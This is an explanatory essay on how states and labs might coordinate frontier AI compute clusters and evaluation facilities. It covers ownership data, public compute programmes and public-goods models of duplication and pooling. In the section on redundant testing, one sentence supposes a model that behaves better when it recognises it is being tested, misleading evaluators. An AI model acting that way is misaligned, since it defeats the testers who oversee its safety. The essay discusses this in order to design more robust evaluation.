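# Coordinating Frontier AI Compute and Evaluation Facilities Among States and Labs

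## What is being coordinated, and who provides it?

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Developing such models depends on two kinds of costly infrastructure: computing clusters, where companies train and run them, and evaluation facilities, where testers examine them for dangerous capabilities. States and companies provide this infrastructure, and their coordination ranges from exchanging plans to jointly owning a site. "Compute" is shorthand for processing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres. A lab is a company that develops frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

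Money buys compute if chips and electricity are available. An evaluation facility needs both money and a lab's consent to examine an unreleased model, and it can't buy that consent from a supplier.

### Compute clusters

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system. Most clusters sit in one large data centre, because chips that share a task constantly exchange data, which is less efficient over distance. Analysts usually measure clusters in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The leading data centres of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the world's stock of AI hardware, projected that the largest site in 2026 would have 1.4 million. That site is Colossus 2 in Memphis,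 Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's lab xAI.

During training, a model learns from a large body of data. This takes more computation than any other part of development and uses many thousands of closely linked chips for weeks or months. Inference, or running a finished model, consists of many small jobs. An operator can run copies of the same model in several places at once, and the load rises and falls with the number of users.

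The hardware needs differ too. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian technology-news report, describes Epoch AI's attempt to measure the difference. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the combined peak processing speed of all AI chips sold to date grew by a factor of 2.6. Their estimated capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks in many steps, grew by a factor of 4.6. It grew faster because agentic inference depends on the size and speed of a chip's memory and on the links between chips, which improved most in newer designs. These capacity figures are calculated, and when Epoch AI checked the calculation against a real model, one of the newest chips delivered about half the predicted throughput. Even so, a country's total in H100-equivalents is a poor guide to how many users it could serve.

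Evaluation is mostly inference under unusual conditions. Testers run the same task many times, often give the model tools and hours of working time, and sometimes retrain it slightly to find out what it could do without its safeguards. This takes little compute compared with a training run. Timing is the harder constraint because demand comes in bursts shortly before a release.

### Evaluation facilities

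An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluation facility consists of staff, secure computing, test environments and access to the model. The staff must include experts in the dangerous subject, such as virology or network intrusion, as well as in machine learning. A test environment may be a set of questions that the lab has not seen, or a simulated company network inside a sandbox, which is a software enclosure meant to keep the model from affecting real systems.

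A government cannot build access to a lab's models, so the lab has to grant it. A model's weights, the numbers from training that make up the model, are among a lab's most valuable property, and labs rarely let them leave their control. An outside tester therefore usually sends requests to a model that stays on machines the lab owns or rents. The lab decides which version the tester sees and for how many days, whether the safeguards are on, and what the tester may publish. When a lab grants this access before releasing the model, it is called pre-deployment access.

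Testers do not depend entirely on labs for access. Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it as a customer, within the lab's terms of use. Some developers publish their models' weights, and testers can run those models on their own hardware without asking permission. The EU's AI Act also allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, without the developer's consent. The British and American government testers, by contrast, began with voluntary agreements.

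### The providers and what each controls

Labs control a model's weights, its release date and most of its testing. Most labs do not own their chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The chips belong largely to cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also hold the buildings and electricity contracts and decide which customers get capacity. Google is also the parent of a lab. Governments control permits, grid connections and, in the United States, export licences for the most advanced chips, so they can influence where clusters are built without owning any.

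Governments also run computing programmes, chiefly for researchers. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes the main ones. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) combines government supercomputers with cloud credits and other resources that companies donate. Most of the capacity it allocates belongs to others. Its total came to roughly 5,000 H100s, which Nagar and Eaves consider too little for the country's research community. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power available to OpenAI alone at the end of 2025 is about 340 times that figure.

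China's state has gone further with its National Integrated Computing Power Network, launched in 2021, which treats compute as something like a public utility. A companion programme places data centres in western provinces, where clean energy is cheaper, to serve users elsewhere. The intended users include Chinese firms as well as universities. India has begun a smaller scheme, an online marketplace for computing time. A group of European states acts together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which has a budget of about 7 billion euros for 2021 to 2027 and gives researchers free time on shared supercomputers. The EU also plans much larger "gigafactories".

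The best-known government testing bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. They control their staff and tests and, as state bodies, have some access to classified knowledge about weapons and cyber operations. An international network links such institutes. Private evaluators control only their methods and staff. Two examples are METR, a Californian non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Both depend on labs for early access to their models.

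### Where the compute is, who owns it and who uses it

The most recent country figures come from customs and production records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is still rising, and reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, so much of its disadvantage lies in the quality of its chips.

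An older method, which counts known clusters, gives similar results for the United States and less certain ones for other countries. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced clusters in the United States and less than 5 percent of high-performance AI compute in the EU. The paper appeared in June 2026, but its US figure dates from May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributed 15 percent of the performance in a similar dataset to China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese entries in such data as a lower bound because little information about China's computing centres is public.

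Europe's shortfall is so large that the choice of method hardly matters. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors estimate that the continent's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than the single Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. They found no major operating concentration of AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Any of these shares also goes out of date quickly, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

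Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI's data do not capture every owner.

Use follows a different pattern. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15 percent of the compute then in operation. Anthropic probably had a million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. The five developers with the most compute, including the labs inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world total. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, ordinary cloud customers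 and other uses. The estimates are tentative, as their author stresses, and those for Google and Meta are the weakest because neither company publishes how it divides its chips between frontier models and other work.

The labs' share may not stay so low. According to the same analysis, if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent of the world's compute and their compute grew a third faster than the world's, they would hold about 80 percent within five years. A state that hoped to rent capacity for its own researchers would then have to compete with two dominant customers while renting from a handful of dominant owners.

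All these roles can be separate even at a single site. Colossus 1 stands in Tennessee and belongs to xAI, but in 2026 Anthropic, a direct competitor, agreed to rent all of it and part of Colossus 2 for up to 15 billion dollars a year. The roles can also be split across borders. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China can use roughly 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about a million of them in foreign clouds that Chinese customers reach remotely, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. If that is right, a map of chips by location leaves out more than a fifth of what China can use. But the total is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at 2.8 million, also counting remote access, but presents only the order of magnitude as reliable and lists remote use and smuggling as the largest unknowns.

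*人工智能计算主权*, by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, divides a country's hold on compute into separate questions: how much compute is on its territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip vendors. A European state may do well on the first and poorly on the others if an American company owns and runs the site with American chips. The state's courts and inspectors can reach the building, but the company also answers to the US government, which may restrict the next delivery of chips. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, similarly distinguish activity in a country from activity by firms headquartered there, across the whole AI supply chain. They caution that neither link by itself establishes government control.

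### Degrees of coordination

States and labs can coordinate to very different degrees. The table lists five, each with an example for compute and another for evaluation facilities. Some of the examples exist, while others are only proposals or possibilities.

| Degree | What the participants do | Compute | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Tell one another what they have, plan or have found | An international registry of AI chips | Testers share results and failures |
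| Common standards | Follow the same rules in separate facilities | Shared rules for reporting incidents | Agreed test methods; mutual recognition |
| Joint purchasing | Buy together to divide costs or get better terms | States co-finance a supercomputer | Institutes commission one test environment |
| Shared use | Draw on one stock of capacity under agreed rules | Researchers apply for time on EuroHPC machines | Several testers work at one secure site |
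| Joint ownership | Own and govern one facility together | A multinational AI "megaproject" | An international testing body |

Mutual recognition means that each country accepts a test done properly in another. Shared use is also called pooling. Sastry and colleagues include the chip registry and the megaproject in their list of options, but they don't agree among themselves on which options are desirable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think democracies should adopt common reporting standards and approve one another's investments faster.

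Arrangements can combine these degrees or skip some of them. NAIRR offers shared use of machines that remain separately owned, and EuroHPC combines joint purchasing with shared use. The lease of Colossus 1 moved a very large amount of capacity from one lab to another without any joint planning. The kind of difficulty also changes from one row to the next. Even exchanging information can expose commercial or military secrets, while joint ownership requires the partners to agree on where to put the facility, who pays and whose work goes first.

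How far a state should go depends on what it fears and what it hopes to gain. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, put this into a small model. Openness to international participation, *O*, runs from 0 (isolation) to 1 (full integration). It brings a benefit of *g* ln(1 + *kO*), which flattens out as openness grows, and an exposure cost of *pO*. The government gives weight α to national control and 1 − α to the benefits of openness, and λ is its sensitivity to risk. At the best level of openness, one more step adds as much benefit as cost:

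(1 − α)*gk* / (1 + *kO*) = λ*p*, and so *O* = (1 − α)*g* / (λ*p*) − 1/*k*

whenever the result lies between 0 and 1. A state that prizes control or fears dependence will choose less openness, and one with more to gain from partners will choose more. The two authors, both at the consultancy Accenture, do not measure these quantities, so the formula orders the considerations without settling any case. It also leaves out a possibility that matters a good deal for small states. National capacity in the model depends only on what a country spends at home, whereas joint purchasing might give it a stake in a cluster that it could never afford alone.

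### Timeline

- **November 2023:** AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England; launch of the UK AI Safety Institute
- **January 2024:** start of the NAIRR pilot in the United States
- **May 2024:** AI summit in Seoul
- **November 2024:** first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco
- **December 2024:** selection of the first EU "AI factories"
- **January 2025:** announcement of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project
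- **February 2025:** AI Action Summit in Paris; announcement of the EU gigafactories; new name for the UK institute, now the AI Security Institute
- **June 2025:** conversion of the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI; 76 expressions of interest in the EU gigafactories
- **December 2025:** new name for the testing network, now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science
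- **February 2026:** AI Impact Summit in New Delhi
- **May 2026:** Anthropic's agreement to rent Colossus 1
- **Autumn 2026:** change of name from CAISI to CAISSI

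## Why might states and labs build too much, too little or the wrong thing on their own?

Separate building does no harm in itself. A government that buys chips for its own universities, pays the full price and keeps all the benefit has good reason to buy about the right number. Its decision is more likely to go wrong when part of the cost or benefit falls on someone who has no say in it, which economists call an externality or a spillover. Even without spillovers, separate builders can waste money if each keeps a reserve where one shared reserve would do. Economists developed the theory of these problems decades before frontier AI, with national defence, roads and city walls in mind, so applying it to clusters and evaluation facilities takes some judgement.

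### Goods that several users can share

The modern theory starts with an article of two and a half pages, "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954). In it Paul Samuelson put into mathematical form ideas that he traced to earlier Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. He separated goods that one person uses up, such as bread, from goods that everyone can use at once, such as national defence. The efficient amount of bread is the one at which each buyer values one more loaf at what it costs to make. Everyone benefits from the same unit of defence, so a planner has to add their valuations together before comparing them with the cost. If MV is what each country would pay for one more unit and MC is what that unit costs, the condition is

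MV₁ + MV₂ + … + MVₙ = MC

Suppose three governments could use the same simulated company network to test whether AI models can break into computers. The network costs 10 million euros and is worth 6 million to the first government, 5 million to the second and 4 million to the third. None of them would build it alone, although together they value it at 15 million. They could split the cost in proportion to what each says the network is worth to it, but then each has a reason to understate. If the first government declares 1 million and the others are honest, the declared total still reaches 10 million and the first pays 1 million instead of 4 million. If the second also declares 1 million, the total falls to 6 million, which is less than the cost, and the network isn't built.

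Samuelson thought that neither markets nor voluntary contributions could overcome this. *The Economist as Social Physician*, Hammond's history of the theory, finds no workable alternative in Samuelson's papers. The early critics Stephen Enke and Julius Margolis objected that most of what governments provide does not fit Samuelson's definition. Roads and hospitals, for example, serve each user less well when crowded. Samuelson conceded the point and replied that he had described an extreme case, and that most public functions blend the public and private extremes.

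That reply fits an evaluation facility fairly well. Its test questions are close to the public extreme because several institutes can run the same ones, but its specialists are closer to the private extreme, since a virologist who spends a week on one model cannot spend that week on another. Unlike national defence, a test can also lose value as more users share it. Each additional user makes a leak more likely, and if developers train a model on the questions, a good score no longer means much.

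Compute is further from the public extreme. James Buchanan's chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* gives the strict criterion that serving one more user of a pure public good costs nothing. A chip running one country's job is unavailable to another, so a cluster is a private good that its owners may share. The case for coordinating compute therefore has to rest on something other than the chips themselves, such as how people use them, how their builders react to one another, or the reserves each builder keeps.

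### Two states and a spillover

A small model puts numbers on the reactions. Two states each choose a capacity, *g* for the first and *h* for the second. The first state's net benefit is

*a* ln(*g* + *sh*) − *cg*

Here *a* is the value the state puts on capacity and *c* is the cost of a unit. The spillover *s*, between −1 and 1, is the amount each unit of the neighbour's capacity adds to or subtracts from the state's own. The logarithm makes each extra unit less valuable than the one before. The second state faces the same problem with *g* and *h* swapped.

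Left alone, a state adds capacity until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs:

*a* / (*g* + *sh*) = *c*, and so *g* = *a*/*c* − *sh*

Because the states are alike, *g* equals *h*, and each builds (*a*/*c*)/(1 + *s*). A planner who cares about both would also count each unit's effect on the neighbour. If both build *g*, each has a net benefit of *a* ln((1 + *s*)*g*) − *cg*, which is highest at *g* = *a*/*c* whatever the spillover. The table sets *a* at 100 and *c* at 1, and its last column gives the gain in the same units as cost.

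| Spillover *s* | Each state builds alone | Joint best for each | Gain to each from the joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 100 | 7 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 200 | 100 | 31 |

With a spillover of 0.5, each state leaves part of the work to the other, and both build too little. The shortfall grows with the number of states. With five states, each would build only 33, although together they would still do best if each built 100.

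With a spillover of −0.5, each unit one state builds cancels half a unit of the other's, as might happen in a military or commercial race. If both start at 100, the first state wants 150. The second then wants 175, the first raises its target to 187.5, and they continue until both reach 200. Neither state is then ahead, and each has spent more on its second hundred units than it gained from them.

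States of unequal size behave differently from equal ones. If the positive spillover is still 0.5 but the second state values capacity only half as much as the first, the second state builds nothing, because the first state's 100 units already give it all the capacity it would pay for. In the jointly best plan, the first state builds 150 units and the second still builds nothing. The second state should therefore help pay for its neighbour's facility rather than build its own.

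Research is the standard example of a positive spillover, because other firms and countries learn from results they did not pay for. Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) has an optional component that simulates the resulting underinvestment in AI hardware and software research. The user sets the gap between what AI research returns to society and what the investor takes into account, so the simulation shows the consequences of underinvestment but does not estimate how much exists. The component also covers only benefits to others. Someone who thinks a larger cluster mainly puts pressure on a rival would assume a negative spillover instead.

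A government in a race may reasonably object to a joint best that counts its rival's benefit equally with its own, especially if the rival would use frontier AI to coerce others. But in the model, even a state that gives no weight to its rival's welfare does better when both hold back. Its net benefit is 291 when both build 100, against 261 when both build 200. That comparison would change for a state that expected to win outright and drive its rival from the field, a possibility the model leaves out. The harder problem is trust. If one state keeps to 100 and the other secretly builds 150, the cheating state's net benefit rises to 311 and the other's falls to 222. An agreement to hold back would therefore do little good unless each side can see what the other has built.

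Spillovers may be positive for some kinds of capacity and negative for others. When one institute finds a dangerous flaw and the lab repairs it, users in every country are safer, so evaluation probably has a positive spillover even between rival states. Training compute may have a negative spillover between the same states. They could build too many clusters and too few evaluation facilities at the same time, and comparing their total spending on AI would not reveal either error.

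A large order for chips raises the price for other buyers, but this is not by itself a negative spillover, because it moves money from buyers to sellers and need not mean that anyone has built too much. By contrast, governments that outbid one another with subsidies for the same data centre may all end up worse off.

### How separate efforts add up

The model treats capacity as cumulative, so a unit from one state can partly replace a unit from another. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a common good can combine in other ways. Under his best-shot rule, the community gets only the largest single contribution, and under his weakest-link rule, only the smallest. He found that members fall short of the efficient amount by more under best shot than when contributions are summed, and by less under weakest link.

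Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the same three cases to the reliability and security of computer systems, using the defence of a city as an illustration. The city's safety may depend on the total work that the builders put into one wall, on the height of the wall's lowest point, or on the highest of several walls. Neither economist was writing about AI, so which case fits which kind of infrastructure is a matter of interpretation.

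Total compute comes closest to the case where the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's contributions, at least among states that can use one another's chips. In Varian's version of this case, the participant with the most to gain per unit of cost does all the work and the others free-ride. That participant may not be the one that can build most cheaply. A state with an urgent need for compute and expensive electricity might build a cluster because its neighbour, which has cheap electricity and little interest in AI, has no reason to. Each state would be making a sensible decision for itself, but both would do better if the first paid the second to host the cluster.

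A good test suite is more like a "best-shot" public good. What anyone learns about a given danger depends largely on the most revealing test, and five mediocre tests can't replace it. Every institute can hope that another will do the expensive work, so the test may never be built. It is just as easy to imagine several institutes building similar suites without knowing of one another. It is usually most efficient for whoever can build the test at the lowest cost to do so. An institute that already has the specialists and the classified knowledge should therefore build it, and the others should contribute money.

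The security of model weights is closer to a weakest-link problem. If several sites hold copies of the same weights, a thief needs to break into only one of them. Suppose four sites each face a 1 percent chance of theft in a given year and a fifth faces 10 percent. The chance of a theft somewhere is then 13.5 percent. Perfect security at the four better sites would reduce this only to 10 percent, while raising the fifth to their standard would reduce it to below 5 percent. This matters for joint evaluation because each facility that receives a copy of the weights is another place they could be stolen from.

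Hirshleifer's result gives some grounds for optimism here. There is less free riding because nobody can rely on a partner's good security to make up for their own weak security. In Varian's model, any number of identical participants can reach the efficient level of protection without a central authority. Real participants differ, though, and the one that gains least from protection relative to its cost sets the level for everybody. As participants with varied costs join, the highest cost among them tends to rise, so security tends to fall.

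Experiments support the ranking. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had participants contribute one after another and found the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot, as theory predicts. But in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"*, Barbieri and Malueg show theoretically that when each participant knows only its own costs, even the best outcome they can reach voluntarily is inefficient. Private knowledge of costs is probably the more realistic assumption for securing model weights, because labs and governments seldom disclose what their security costs or where it is weak.

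The three cases also call for different remedies. Where efforts add up, Varian would fine whoever could have prevented a failure at the lowest cost, and set the fine equal to the harm to the others. Where the outcome depends on the weakest link, he found that making a participant pay for every failure does not generally produce the right effort. A standard of due care works better, with participants paying for a failure only if they fell below the standard. This is an argument for requiring everyone who holds a copy of a model's weights to meet a common minimum standard of security.

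Even sharing plans, the mildest form of coordination, can help or hurt, depending on how the participants' efforts combine. If protection depends on the weakest link and one participant visibly acts first, the others have reason to match it, and the group reaches the best level it could sustain voluntarily. If efforts add up, the first to announce may commit itself to doing little and leave the rest to its partner. The total is then no higher than if both had decided at once, and it may be lower. A state that publishes a modest plan for compute could therefore be informing its neighbours or leaving them to pay for the rest.

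### When a second test is worth paying for

Two institutes may have good reason to test for the same danger, because tests fail and a second one can catch what the first missed. Best-shot reasoning suggests that the second test wastes money, but this assumes that everyone knows which test is best and can rely on its result. If one test misses a danger 30 percent of the time and another independently misses it at the same rate, both miss it in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of cases. If the two tests share the same flaw, both still miss it in 30 percent of cases, and the second test doesn't help.

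Most pairs of tests will fall somewhere in between. If *p* is the rate at which each test misses the danger and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both miss it with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose two tests each miss 30 percent of dangers. Together they miss 9 percent if their misses are independent, but 19.5 percent if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose also that the money for the second test could instead improve the first until it missed only 15 percent. Buying the second test would then be the better choice if it were independent, but not if it were half-correlated. The value of redundancy therefore depends on how differently the second institute works, which can't be judged from the number of institutes.

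Two institutes can share the same flaws in several ways. They may use the same question set or the same misconfigured sandbox. A lab may give both a version of the model that differs from the one it later sells. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could mislead both, even if they had never spoken to each other. Two national institutes with separate budgets may therefore be less independent than two teams in one building that use different methods.

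This is in tension with efforts to make testing cheaper. When countries accept each other's results, they avoid repeating work but lose the chance that a second country would notice something the first missed. Common methods make results easier to compare, but also make it more likely that everyone overlooks the same thing. One sensible division would be to share the expensive parts that have little influence on judgement, such as secure rooms and computing, and leave test design to separate teams. But the computing environment can also be the source of a flaw, so someone would still have to check it independently.

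Adding a second test also delays more safe models. If each test wrongly flags 10 percent of safe models, and a flag from either is enough to delay a release, two independent tests will delay 19 percent of safe models. The extra delays may be justified for a danger such as help with a biological weapon but excessive for a minor fault. A lab trying to meet a launch date and a government trying to protect its population are likely to disagree about which dangers justify a second test.

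States can duplicate compute so that essential work continues if one cluster loses power. A second cluster offers much less protection if both depend on the same electricity grid, or on chips that the same foreign government could stop exporting.

### What a shared reserve saves

Besides redundancy in case of failure, users need a reserve for weeks when demand is high. For example, four users might each need 1,000 chips on average, with a standard deviation of 300. If each wants a reserve of two standard deviations, or 600 chips, they need 4 × 1,600 = 6,400 chips in total with separate clusters.

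If they pool, their average needs still add up to 4,000. Their peaks rarely coincide, so the variation in the total is smaller than the sum of the separate variations. For *n* users with standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ between any two, the total has a standard deviation of

σ √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ)

If the four users' demands are independent, the standard deviation of their combined demand is 600 chips. A pool with a reserve of twice that needs 4,000 + 1,200 = 5,200 chips, 19 percent fewer than separate facilities would need. If the demands have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation rises to about 949 and the pool needs about 5,900 chips, a reduction of only 8 percent. If all four users always peaked together, pooling would not reduce the number of chips needed.

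Evaluation is probably one of the less favourable cases for pooling, because competing labs may well release at about the same time and so need to test at the same time. At a correlation of 0.5 between users' demand, four users need a reserve of about 474 chips each, and adding more users cannot bring that below 424. Adding users with different calendars helps more than adding users with the same one. A pool that served universities most of the year and testing institutes before major releases might therefore do better than one that served only testing institutes.

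Besides reducing the reserves needed, pooling allows larger jobs and makes shortages less frequent. If the chips were at one site and the other users stood aside, the pool could run a job that needs 4,000 chips at once, which is too large for any of the four separate 1,600-chip clusters. If demands are independent and normally distributed, each separate cluster is too small about 2 percent of the time, so at least one of the four users is short about 9 percent of the time, usually while another has chips to spare. The pool is short only about 2 percent of the time.

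Those rare shortages can be awkward because they affect everyone at once and somebody has to wait. A government that expects to need its chips in a crisis may prefer to pay for its own reserve if it suspects its partners would need theirs at the same time. The saving from pooling also depends on any user being able to run any job on any chip. Security rules, data-protection law or incompatible hardware can divide a pool into parts that cannot run each other's jobs, which removes most of the saving.

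A study of one supercomputer gives an idea of what coordination can achieve under much easier conditions than states and labs face. In *The Economics of Spatial Coordination in Critical Infrastructure Investment*, Diamond and Gilbert (2025) studied Titan, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. Titan had 18,688 graphics processors of the same type, in cages of about 32 that shared cooling and power. For each quarter from late 2015 to late 2018, the study recorded whether the operators kept or replaced the chip at each of 12,915 positions in the machine.

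Operators replaced 3.87 percent of chips in a quarter if they had replaced another in the same cage the quarter before, and 2.31 percent otherwise. Diamond and Gilbert compared a model in which operators treat every chip separately with one in which they also consider the state of neighbouring chips, and the second fitted the records better. They inferred that a recent replacement nearby adds a benefit equal to 10.1 percent of the cost of replacing a chip, and that each neighbour that fails in the same quarter adds 3.4 percent. A technician who has already shut down a cabinet can change several chips in one visit, and a failure nearby may be a sign of heat damage. Operators responded about ten times as strongly to failing neighbours in the hottest cages as in the coolest.

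These percentages measure benefits in units of utility, inferred from the operators' choices, not money saved. The study had no cost data and did not test whether the operators coordinated well, and its standard errors are preliminary. It also excluded mass replacements under warranty and chips that had moved within the machine, so the result applies to routine maintenance.

The 10 percent figure should not be applied to a group of rival governments. Titan had one public operator, which bore the cost of every replacement and kept the benefit, so there were no spillovers between owners. The operator also knew the condition of all its chips and had no competitor to hide it from. Diamond and Gilbert count this absence of strategic competition as an advantage of their setting because it isolates the gain from coordination, but competition and secrecy are most of the difficulty between governments.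 The gain also came from sharing a technician's visit to one cabinet, which two countries cannot do. The study did not examine the decisions that matter most between states, such as whether to build at all, where to build, and who pays.

### Would a joint decision do better?

In 1972, Wallace Oates set out the classic objection to having a joint body take over when separate decisions go wrong. He assumed that a central government provides every district with the same amount of a public good, while local governments can each choose their own. His decentralisation theorem holds that local provision is then better when there are no spillovers and districts want different amounts. When spillovers exist, central provision is better only if the benefit of taking them into account outweighs the loss from giving every district the same amount.

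Two unlike countries can illustrate the trade-off. Let a country's benefit from testing capacity be

*m*[(1 − κ) ln *g* + κ ln *h*]

where *g* is its own capacity, *h* is its neighbour's, *m* is how much it cares about testing, and κ is the share of that concern which attaches to the neighbour's facility. Capacity costs 1 per unit. On its own, each country builds *m*(1 − κ). A joint body that must give both the same amount builds the average of the two values of *m*. If these are 120 and 40, the joint body produces the higher total benefit only once κ exceeds about 0.2. For more similar countries, with values of 90 and 70, it does so once κ exceeds about 0.1.

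By this reasoning, who should provide an evaluation depends on who benefits from it. Whether a model's safeguards work in Portuguese matters mostly where people speak Portuguese, so other countries may reasonably decline to pay for that test. The case for joint provision is stronger for tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, even among countries with very different priorities, because an outbreak would cross borders.

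*Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods* (Besley and Coate, 2003) rejected the assumption that a central government must provide the same level of a public good everywhere. Central governments build roads and airports of different sizes in different regions. A benevolent planner could do the same for any public good and would never do worse than separate governments. Any case for separate provision must therefore depend on how joint bodies actually make decisions.

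In their explanation, when districts share all costs, each pays only part of the price of its own projects, so each wants more than it would buy alone. In a legislature of local representatives, a bare majority may spend the common money on its own districts and neglect the others, and nobody knows in advance who will be in the majority. If the representatives instead try to respect one another's wishes, voters have an incentive to elect someone who wants more spending than they do, and the legislature spends too much on every district. Even districts with identical tastes may then do better deciding separately if spillovers are small, whereas under Oates's assumptions they would do better deciding together. Large spillovers reduce the conflict, because each district values a neighbour's project almost as much as its own.

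The same incentive could easily appear in a joint compute programme. If ten states split the cost of a cluster equally, the host pays only 10 for a site that costs 100. It would gain from a site that brought it benefits worth 11, even if the other nine states got nothing. Partners might also spread the money over several small clusters so that each gets one, even when a single large cluster would serve their researchers better.

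Unlike members of the legislature in Besley and Coate's model, states can often veto a joint project or leave. This protects them from a hostile majority, but it also lets a single state delay a project that all the others want. Besley and Coate's result is best understood as a reason to look closely at how a joint body divides its costs, rather than as proof that joint bodies fail.

The problem remains if states make their own decisions but a common fund subsidises them. According to *Local agency costs of political centralization* (2021), subsidies across regions can loosen local budgets and encourage people to misrepresent how much of a public good they want. A state has the same incentive when it decides how large a cluster to request and the common fund pays half the bill.

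## Has separate building left computing capacity idle or misplaced?

Most of the evidence on whether separate builders have put up too much computing capacity, or the wrong kind, comes from China, where local governments and state companies built data centres faster than customers arrived. Published figures for how much of that capacity is in use range from under 5 percent to over 70 percent, and much of the gap exists because people counted different things.

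### Telling duplication from mismatch

Duplication means that several actors each pay for capacity that a single actor could have provided for all of them at lower total cost. Two half-empty data centres are evidence of duplication only if either could have done the other's work, which would require their chips to run the same software, be free at the same hours and be open to the same users. Mismatch means that capacity is of the wrong kind, in the wrong place or available at the wrong time. It typically shows up as idle chips alongside a queue of jobs that those chips cannot run.

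| Explanation | Are chips idle? | Are users waiting? | Could the idle chips do the waiting work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Yes, at several similar sites | Few or none | There is little work waiting |
| Mismatch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unshared capacity | Yes | Yes | Yes, if users could find and reach it |
| Shortage | No | Yes | No chips are idle |
| Sensible reserve | Yes, except at peaks | No | The owner keeps them for the next peak |

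A low utilisation rate is consistent with every row except shortage, so it doesn't by itself prove duplication or mismatch. The rate also depends on what is measured. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* reports a talk of November 2026 by Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, who distinguished three rates: how much equipment is in the racks, how much of that equipment customers have booked, and how much productive work the equipment does.

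Suppose a centre has installed 90 percent of its planned chips, customers have booked 80 percent of those, and the booked chips run at 45 percent of their theoretical speed. Its owner could truthfully report 90 percent, while a critic who multiplied the three figures would get 32 percent. Yet 45 percent is a good result for chips in training. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to China's industry ministry, rates 40 to 50 percent as excellent. Reserves lower the rate further, because a user who keeps 1,600 chips for an average need of 1,000, as in the earlier pooling example, deliberately leaves more than a third of them idle on average.

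A new centre needs time to find customers, so its opening date matters. A small centre in Lichuan, a county-level city in central China, began offering a full set of DeepSeek's models in February 2025 and was more than 80 percent full three months later, according to CAICT.

Queues and refused applications at public computing programmes can overstate a shortage, because users ask for more of something free than they would buy. Customers who keep paying as prices rise are better evidence of a shortage.

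### China's local data centres

The boom began in 2022 with China's westward data-centre programme, Eastern Data, Western Computing. Local officials saw a chance to attract investment. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an analysis from an Australian policy institute, describes subsidies, tax breaks and cheap rents for builders. Shaanxi, which the central government had not chosen as a hub, built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one. A project manager told Reuters that many investors built without studying demand because they expected government bodies and state-owned firms to buy the capacity (Malay Mail, 2025).

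There seems to be no agreed count of China's AI data centres. Pan (2024), in *China sees glut of AI data centres*, cites a government-backed think tank that knew of more than 250 built or under construction by June 2024. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* gives more than 500 announced projects and at least 150 completed by the end of 2024. By June 2025, an official at CAICT cited at least 7,000 licensed computing centres, which must include many small or conventional ones.

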